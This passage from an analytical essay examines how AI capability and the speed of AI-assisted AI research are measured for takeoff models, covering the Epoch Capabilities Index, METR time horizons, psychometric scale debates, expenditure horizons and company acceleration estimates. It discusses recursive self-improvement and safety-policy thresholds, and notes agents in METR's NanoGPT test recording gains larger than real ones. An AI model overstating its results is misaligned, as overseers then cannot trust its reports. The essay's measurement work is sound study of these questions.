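| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every group, including committees of experts |
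| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Benchmarks from before 2023 | Unknown, as no recent leading model has taken the main tests |

The first row may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came out a few weeks later. The second row mainly shows that models can recall facts from many fields, which is only part of doing science.

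The four-score version predicts missing results much better than a single score, so one dimension is clearly too few once people are included. It is less clear that four is the right number. Only 6 per cent of the table had entries, and when the researchers repeated the calculation, they got different sets of abilities. The results stabilised only after they added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, so the estimated dates when AI would overtake them changed by months or years.

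Therefore, no single ECI score marks human level. A modeller who needs a starting point for takeoff has to choose particular abilities, such as those used in AI research, and compare people and models on those.

### How the choice of tests affects the result

The index's growth rate doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. Rosetta Stone recalculated the rate with random groups of benchmarks left out, and 95 per cent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

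They also checked whether companies inflate their scores by preparing for well-known tests. They compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or two to three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Neither check can reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share. The researchers acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The method also gives extra weight to any field with many separate benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions stayed the same.

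A more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. If every model scores zero on a test, the test cannot help rank them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, so a model's place in the index depends on tests that are moderately difficult for it. A test of whether AI could run a laboratory for five years would have no effect on today's rankings, even if that ability is very important.

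This may have contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models were especially good at mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. If benchmark designers responded by writing harder problems of the same kind, the index would have come to rely more on the abilities that were improving fastest. METR's time horizon shows a similar acceleration, but it also uses mostly automatically scored programming tasks, so it could share this bias. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined in April 2026. That makes a real acceleration likely in the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, but it is weaker evidence about other work.

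Sparse overlap between tests causes a different kind of error. In the example with models A, B and C, the comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If a few faulty questions had lowered B's score on the old test from 88 to 80 per cent, C's lead over A would have fallen from 40 points to 34, a difference of about five months of progress at 14 points a year. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's internal version of the index has a similar weakness, because few scores connect the company's own benchmarks to the public ones.

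Errors in a score matter most when the score is near 0 or 100 per cent. With a slope of 0.1, an improvement from 50 to 51 per cent corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent corresponds to 7. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses each benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise to calculate how precisely the benchmark can measure models at different levels of capability. The newest tests have the opposite problem to saturated ones, because few models do well on them. The Rosetta Stone researchers think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests as a result.

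The index has no maximum score, so it suits a takeoff model better than any single benchmark does. But it can continue to measure progress only if people keep writing tests that the best models partly fail, and if enough models take both old and new tests. During a fast takeoff, models might saturate tests faster than people could write new ones.

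## Does "twice as capable" mean anything?

"Twice as capable" has a clear meaning once somebody says what doubled, such as the length of task a model can complete or the money it saves. Nobody has found a measurement that gives the phrase a meaning for capability in general.

The two best-known charts of AI progress show the difficulty. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, which looks like steady improvement. Over the same period, METR's time horizon has grown exponentially.

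The two charts are consistent because the index closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon. According to Epoch AI, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about five index points when the index was launched, so relabelling the vertical axis would roughly turn one chart into the other.

### The same test results on two scales

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the charts show nearly the same data on different scales. He looked at the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. Over time, this raw score follows almost the same path as the logarithm of the horizon, with each doubling of the horizon matching a gain of about 6 percentage points.

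The figure of 6 comes from the range of METR's tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If METR had spread its tasks evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 6 per cent of them. A model that completed another 6 per cent of the tasks would then have a horizon twice as long.

The exponential trend is still an empirical finding, because METR timed people separately from the AI runs and could have found that human time was unrelated to AI success. But the trend is in minutes, and Lewis doubts that minutes are proportional to ability. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty for them. METR's own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the outside professionals, but few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

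Lewis's best example compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which came out three months later. In the figures Lewis uses, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this increase of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured on a log scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

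Some of that jump may be noise, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the update was only about 40% as large as all the growth before it. But anything that keeps doubling eventually gives the same odd result, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Changing the unit or adding a constant doesn't change this, since neither affects which of two increases is larger.

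Someone could accept the conclusion, because employers pay for work by the hour and a system that can do jobs that take twice as long might be twice as useful. Lewis replies that we would then have to say the same about people. A child who grows up to be a research mathematician would have become many thousands of times better at mathematics, and an AI could be a thousand times better than an average expert while still far from the best.

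### Where the index gets its intervals

Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises. The index's intervals come from this assumption, so the steady progress it appears to show does not settle the matter.

The Rosetta Stone paper also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. This line explained 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4 per cent, so the data give little reason to prefer either. But the two can give different distances between models. Suppose three models score 50, 88 and 98 per cent on a test with a slope of 0.1. The gaps between them are 20 and 19 points of capability on the S-curve, while on the straight line the first gap is nearly four times the second.

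In practice, the third model would also take harder tests, which would reduce the disagreement. Lewis expects that swapping one common curve for another would change the details of the chart more than its overall shape. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. But rank would be a bad measure of progress, because a company could climb a hundred places by releasing a hundred slightly different versions of a model.

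The larger problem remains even if the S-curve fits perfectly. Let C be a model's ECI score, and define a new number K = 2^(C/5), which doubles every five points. Epoch AI's formula then becomes

expected score = K^p / (K^p + B^p)

where B is the benchmark's difficulty on the new scale and p is 7.2 times its old slope. Every predicted score is exactly the same as before. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 on the first scale and 28 times as capable on the second, and no benchmark result could tell us which description is right.

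Epoch AI's formula also requires every benchmark to have the same kind of curve, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all behave this way. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, any stretching of the capability scale fits the data equally well, so the scores give only the order of the models.

### Michell's challenge

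Psychologists have had this argument about people for much longer. Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, said that it classified people and did not measure their intelligence (Michell, 2012, *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*).

The psychologist Joel Michell accuses psychometrics, the field that designs mental tests, of assuming that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Lengths are quantities because they add up: a three-metre rod is as long as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod laid end to end. But it may only be possible to rank abilities. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) points out that psychological theories can sometimes explain why one problem is harder than another, but not what would make it require exactly twice as much ability.

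Michell also describes a paradox. If a test involved no luck or distraction, people would always solve the problems within their ability and always fail the rest. The results would only put the people and problems in order. The intervals in the usual models come from the pattern of errors, so removing the errors would also remove the intervals. In most sciences, removing error makes the measurement more precise.

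AI benchmarks avoid part of this paradox, because a model can score 70 per cent without any luck by reliably solving the easiest 70 per cent of the questions. But the difference between 70 and 80 per cent then depends on how many questions of each difficulty the designers happened to include, so a percentage point is no better as a unit of capability.

*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) defends item response theory against an earlier version of the charge. Researchers regularly test these models and reject the ones that don't fit. No test can isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, because each model also assumes a particular curve and a single underlying ability. But scientists often have to test several assumptions together.

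Michell answers that a good fit means little when test designers throw out the questions that fit badly. A more direct test would compare a stronger person on a harder question with a weaker person on an easier one, because we can't predict who does better just from ranking people by ability and questions by difficulty. If ability and difficulty add and subtract, these comparisons must be consistent with each other. For example, suppose Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Bob does on question 1, and Bob does at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 2. Then Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1.

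Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that assuming a quantity to test a model is ordinary science. But passing the test would not settle a takeoff modeller's choice between C and K.

### What a chess rating secures

In chess, "twice as strong" can have a precise meaning. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of a quantity called Bradley-Terry strength, with 400 points for each factor of ten. If two players have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a/(a + b). Strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent.

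The Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, treats a person answering a question like a player facing an opponent. If the model fits the data, "twice the ability" means twice the odds of a correct answer on every question, easy or hard. It fits only if all the questions distinguish equally well between people of higher and lower ability.

The benchmarks in the index don't meet that condition. Ten more points of capability multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on the first ARC-AGI benchmark. The two benchmarks have the same official difficulty, but a model at 135 should do better on WeirdML and a model at 155 should do better on ARC-AGI, so which one is harder depends on the model's capability.

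Even a perfect Rasch scale would not settle whether ability is rising steadily or exponentially. Michell shows that the model can use either the difference between ability and difficulty or their ratio, with identical predictions. A steady rise in ability in the first version is an exponential rise in the second, just as a steady rise in a chess rating is an exponential rise in strength.

The odds also may not be what we care about. A student who gets 90 per cent of a mathematics test right has nine times the odds of one who gets 50 per cent, but isn't obviously nine times as good at mathematics. Chess largely avoids this problem because being good at it mostly means winning.

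### The case for a logarithm

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. Epoch AI mainly uses the index to see whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

The relationship between intelligence and computing power is a stronger reason to prefer such a scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The Rosetta Stone paper found a similar pattern within families of Llama models, though it built its scale without using data on computing power. We have some reason to prefer a scale on which such a simple law holds, much as physicists prefer a temperature scale that makes the laws of heat simple.

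However, other scales give equally simple laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by a language model's loss, and finds that accuracy grows as the twentieth root of computing power. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about a million times as much computing power. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power on several scales.

| Scale | Effect of ten times the computing power |
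|---|---|
| Capability in the Rosetta Stone paper | 0.39 units more |
| Time horizon, converted from that capability | About 4 times as long |
| Performance compared with people (Redwood Research) | About 1 standard deviation better |
| Accuracy, as one divided by loss | 12 per cent higher |

The first two rows describe the same improvement, first as an addition and then as a multiplication. The third is a rough estimate for effective compute by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, based partly on OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each of these models did about one standard deviation better in competitive programming than the one before. But a standard deviation here describes how much people differ, so it is a doubtful unit for systems that are better than everybody.

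Thorstad argued against an intelligence explosion from a similar premise. Altman draws a more dramatic conclusion because he also claims that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Choosing a logarithmic scale therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which becomes one about what a unit of intelligence can do.

### Measuring ability in money or time

Another solution is to use units that already have a true zero. METR (2026) considers measures that compare how much people and AI agents have to spend to reach the same score, in a common unit such as dollars. If an agent does for $20 what would cost $200 in wages, it costs a tenth as much, and that ratio is meaningful without a theory of intelligence.

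The ratio depends on the target, though. METR thinks that for most tasks today, agents' scores level off faster than people's as spending rises. An agent asked to speed up a program might achieve a modest improvement for a tenth of what a person would cost, but be unable to match the best human result at any price. The market price of work also falls when AI can do it, so a better model could earn less per task than its predecessor did.

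Time saved has a similar problem. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) asks how much more a worker produces if AI speeds up only some tasks, and compares this to how people change their spending when some prices fall. Suppose AI makes a worker ten times as fast at tasks that used to take half the day. If the job needs the same mix of tasks as before, a day's work now takes 0.55 days and output rises about 1.8-fold. If the faster tasks can fully replace the slower ones, the worker can spend the whole day on the faster tasks, and output rises tenfold.

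A common shortcut multiplies the share of time spent on the faster tasks by their extra speed, which here gives a 5.5-fold rise in output. That is too high for a fixed mix of tasks, because it uses the share from before the worker had AI. With AI, those tasks take only 9 per cent of the day, and using that share gives the correct figure of 1.8.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, mainly because we already know why we care about them. They measure what an improvement is worth in a particular economy, but a modeller still has to find out separately how the improvement affects AI research.

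### Do small models catch up?

The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion that matters for policy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with one on a small fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the small developer's models also improve, but more slowly.

The paper proves that the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score. Under some mild conditions, the gap on a measure without a limit closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The ECI grows faster than that, roughly with the logarithm itself, so the leader's advantage on it would keep widening.

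In this example, both developers start with models that fail 20 per cent of the steps in a task. Each year, the small developer halves its error rate and the leader cuts its own to a quarter. The last two columns show how many consecutive steps each model can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success, a simple version of the time horizon.

| Year | Small developer's success per step | Leader's success per step | Gap in points | Small developer's steps in a row | Leader's steps in a row |
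|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 95% | 98.75% | 3.75 | 14 | 55 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 27 | 221 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 99.98% | 0.6 | 111 | 3,549 |

The small developer has nearly caught up on success per step but has fallen 32-fold behind on the length of task. Which result matters depends on the user. The paper describes two hypothetical software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, and the other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. The first engineer would soon stop noticing the difference between the two models, while the second would notice it more every year.

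Export controls on chips raise the same issue. If a fixed level of the dangerous abilities is enough, the controls only delay a rival, but if more ability always brings a further advantage, the controls can keep the rival behind for as long as they last.

Real developers may not fit this model neatly. Leading companies can keep their best algorithms secret, and the gap on a bounded measure can widen for years before it closes.

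### What survives a change of scale

Stretching the scale in the last example doesn't change how long the small developer takes to match the leader. The leader reaches 95 per cent in year 1 and the small developer in year 2, a delay of one year. For 98.75 per cent, the dates are year 2 and year 4, a delay of two years. The small developer is falling further behind in time, even while the gap in scores shrinks. Stretching the scale also can't change which of two models scores higher, or the date when one of them first does a given task.

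Claims about the size of an improvement, such as "twice as capable", "a bigger step than the last release" and "progress is exponential", are meaningful only if they name the quantity being measured. METR's time horizon, for example, has grown exponentially in minutes, but a modeller needs a separate argument to conclude that capability has also grown exponentially.

A change of scale can turn a gradual speed-up into steady progress, but a sudden speed-up is harder to remove. If the index's growth jumps from 8 to 15 points a year, the growth of K at that moment also rises by a factor of 15/8, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the jump by the same number. The apparent break in 2024 would therefore remain if we replaced the index with its exponential.

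The speed-up in 2024 may not reflect faster progress if the scale itself changes partway along. Lewis points out that roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions, while most of the others need many steps. Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a hundred in a row 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 98 per cent right does so only 13 per cent of the time. Models' scores began to rise faster at about the point where they had mastered the single actions. Together with the shift towards reasoning problems in the index's benchmarks, this could explain why both measures speed up in 2024, though Lewis doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

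## Can the speed of AI research be measured directly?

A takeoff depends on how much AI helps people build better AI, so some researchers propose measuring that help instead of intelligence. Research speed can be measured using time, which has a true zero, while capability has no such unit. If a laboratory does in six months what would have taken it a year without AI, its research went twice as fast.

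No laboratory has an identical counterpart that works without AI, so someone has to estimate how long its work would have taken without AI. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 range from a factor of 1.1 to about 12. Some of that range is due to error, and some arises because the low figures are for how fast the company's models improve and the high ones are for how fast its staff work.

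### Faster work and faster progress

Greenblatt defines levels of AI capability by their effect on research labour. An AI system accelerates labour threefold if it is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is employees who have only the AI publicly available in January 2023. The company gets a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months, and may spend as much on running AI as it does on salaries.

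Greenblatt calls such a system a "3x AI". A much higher level is AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. The next level is AI that is far better than people at almost everything, which Greenblatt doesn't try to define precisely. Greenblatt thinks multiples of human labour become less helpful once human intellectual work is obsolete. The levels are therefore better suited to the approach to a takeoff than to its later stages.

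Greenblatt counts only labour because people disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back faster researchers. Staff who work five times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run, so the company's models won't improve five times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the difference is. If better software and more training compute each contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better software takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so with the same chips, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace then takes nine times the labour.

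| Speed of research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 3 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of progress would at first take 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times as much after some months, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

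The square root matters a lot. Tripling discovery would take three times the labour if discovery were proportional to labour, but 81 times if it rose only with the fourth root of labour. Even an exact measurement of overall progress would therefore leave the effect on labour very uncertain.

### Lines of code and staff surveys

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity over quality. An AI may take fifty lines to do what a careful programmer would do in twenty, and coding is only part of research.

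Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless uses the figure to argue that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). All the standard economic models imply this, Kwa argues, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if output depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else gives 2.8 times the output (the square root of 8). Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The assumption about quality is hard to accept when Anthropic itself doubts it. If only a quarter of the code now written were worth as much as the old code, the same calculation would give 1.4 times the output.

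Another method is to ask the researchers. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would do just as well with no AI if its staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

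People may report the speed-up on tasks they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to spend one hour building an interactive chart that would have taken two working days by hand. That is a 16-fold speed-up, but if the chart was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the real gain is one hour. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The answers are still opinions. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

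Even if individuals reported their own speedup accurately, their answers would not give the speedup of the company as a whole. If every programmer works four times as fast but all their experiments wait in the same queue for chips, the company gets results only as fast as the chips can run the experiments.

### The budget at which people catch up

A controlled experiment in which some researchers use AI and others don't would be better, but companies rarely agree to one. In July, METR proposed a more practical test, in which people and AI agents work separately on the same optimisation problem and METR compares what each achieves for the same money. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. METR calls the budget at which their gains are equal the agent's "expenditure horizon".

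Suppose people can speed up a program by 1 per cent for every $2,500 of labour, while an agent quickly finds a 1.2 per cent improvement and then gets stuck. The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, the cost of the human labour needed to match it. People are the better buy only for budgets above that.

METR tried to measure the speed of AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Two prolific contestants told METR that cutting the time by a further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. An AI judge reviewed the recent entries and gave a roughly similar figure, and METR rounded the cost to $2,500.

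METR then started six agents from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, even the longest horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2 per cent, or 20 hours of human work.

Much of the agents' apparent progress was noise. Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to make progress even if every change is useless. When METR retested the final programs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, neither was faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although smaller than they had recorded. METR thinks the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

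The dollar figures are rough because they depend on the cost of human work, which METR estimated from two interviews and an AI's guess. If people need $5,000 for each 1 per cent, the horizon of the agent in the example doubles to $6,000. Its gain is still 1.2 per cent, so the gain is the safer number to use. The setup was also wasteful because the agents had 32 powerful chips available all the time, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs. A thriftier agent would reach its limit sooner, but METR doubts that it would get any further.

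NanoGPT resembles real AI research in some ways. Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for it, cut the training time by 21 per cent and is now widely used on very large models. But the contest has a single agreed score that takes under two minutes to check, whereas testing a method for training the largest models may require millions of dollars of computing power. The result also covers only agents working alone. A person working with an agent might do much better than either alone, or worse, which METR notes has sometimes happened in earlier experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July.

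### Low apples and high apples

It may seem odd that an agent worth $3,000 of human work can't do $6,000 worth if we run it twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing the possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. The agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

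λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, a share λ of the total, and the second represents the high ones. Here x_H and x_A are the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term because it doesn't help find the high apples.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the apples are low and that the agent finds low apples ten times as fast as people do, at 1 per thousand dollars compared with 0.1.

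| Money spent | Share picked by agent alone | Share picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. Spending another $5,000 adds almost nothing, because the agent has already picked nearly every apple it can reach. A sensible buyer would stop at about $1,800, because beyond that point each extra dollar gets more apples if it is spent on people instead of the agent.

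The model explains why agents can make huge gains on some tests and tiny ones on others. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic asked its models to make some training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025 and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Code that can be sped up that much has many easy improvements left, whereas people had already found most of them in the NanoGPT contest. But even careful people can miss easy improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training project over two days, and it found about 20 he had missed, which together gave an 11 per cent improvement.

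The model's main implication for takeoff is that a better agent brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace until an agent with a longer time horizon arrives. Most other models of AI-assisted research assume that better AI raises the pace itself, by speeding up researchers or replacing them. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that frequent releases could make a series of jumps look smooth. The jumps could also become self-sustaining if each doubling of the agents' time horizon led to improvements that more than doubled the horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many easy improvements remain, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to human researchers, though Cunningham and Shetty expect this to matter less in the long run.

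### Other ways to compare agents with people

A METR survey covers the main alternatives to the expenditure horizon. Some describe only the agent, while others compare it with people. Here are six, applied to the apple-picking example, where the score is the share of apples picked.

| Measure | Result in the example | Still useful if agents win on every budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score for $2,000 | 35% | Yes |
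| Agent's cost for a score of 30% | $1,400 | Yes |
| Cost for people to match the agent's $2,000 score | $4,200 | No |
| Expenditure horizon | $5,100 | No |
| Most money the agent can save | $2,300 | No |
| Human cost divided by agent cost for a score of 30% | 2.6 | Yes |

All six describe the same agent. "Most money the agent can save" is the difference between the $1,800 a sensible buyer spends on the agent and the $4,100 it would take people to get the same result. This measure is closest to what a company cares about, but METR considers the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

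The last column matters most for a takeoff. If agents become better value than people on every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions. So the horizon could help show that a takeoff is near, but a modeller would need a different measure after that point. The ratio in the last row would still work, as long as people could reach the chosen score.

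### Anthropic's index

These tests measure what agents contribute to research. The alternative is to check whether a laboratory's models are improving faster, and then estimate how much of the change is due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

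The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

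Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent change look too large and weaken the finding. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's but would not weaken the finding.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace before or after, as the apple-picking model predicts for one better agent. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had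 forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but is substantially uncertain about this. If 80 per cent of the extra progress is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

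Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that this information could help other developers move faster. But readers now have to rely almost entirely on METR's word for the 80 per cent figure, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

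Anthropic's researchers were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the 1.9 is also not the ratio of research speed with AI to research speed without it. The full effect of AI on the pace of research could therefore be larger than METR's comparison shows.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from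 the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that the policy's threshold has been crossed. The index can't show whether it has, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two.

### What the companies count

The three leading American laboratories have each published their own measures, and no two of them count the same thing.

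In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the work went. The whole would go about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, but no faster if Claude took as long as people do. The estimate also leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead.

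In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. But staff choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if staff give better agents harder problems of the same length, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail.

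Google DeepMind, like METR at Anthropic, tracks how fast its models improve. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate up to October, and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress. By then AI wrote most of the company's production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. Gemini 4 Argon did score above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

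Google DeepMind's steady line and Anthropic's 1.9 may differ because one company has found better ways to use AI in research. But each company chose the benchmarks for its own index, and METR's figure for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Until somebody runs both companies' internal models on the same tests, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of index.

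## What do takeoff models use in place of intelligence, and how much depends on it?

Most takeoff models replace intelligence with measures more closely tied to AI research, such as the share of tasks AI can do, the efficiency of its software, or how much it speeds up researchers. Swapping one of these measures for another can make little difference to a forecast. How the modeller extends the trend often matters more, and in one model that choice could move the date when AI automates coding by 21 years.

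The earliest forecasts used the computing speed of the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. These forecasts give a date for human-level AI, but a takeoff model also has to describe how fast AI improves around and after that date.

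### The share of tasks AI could do

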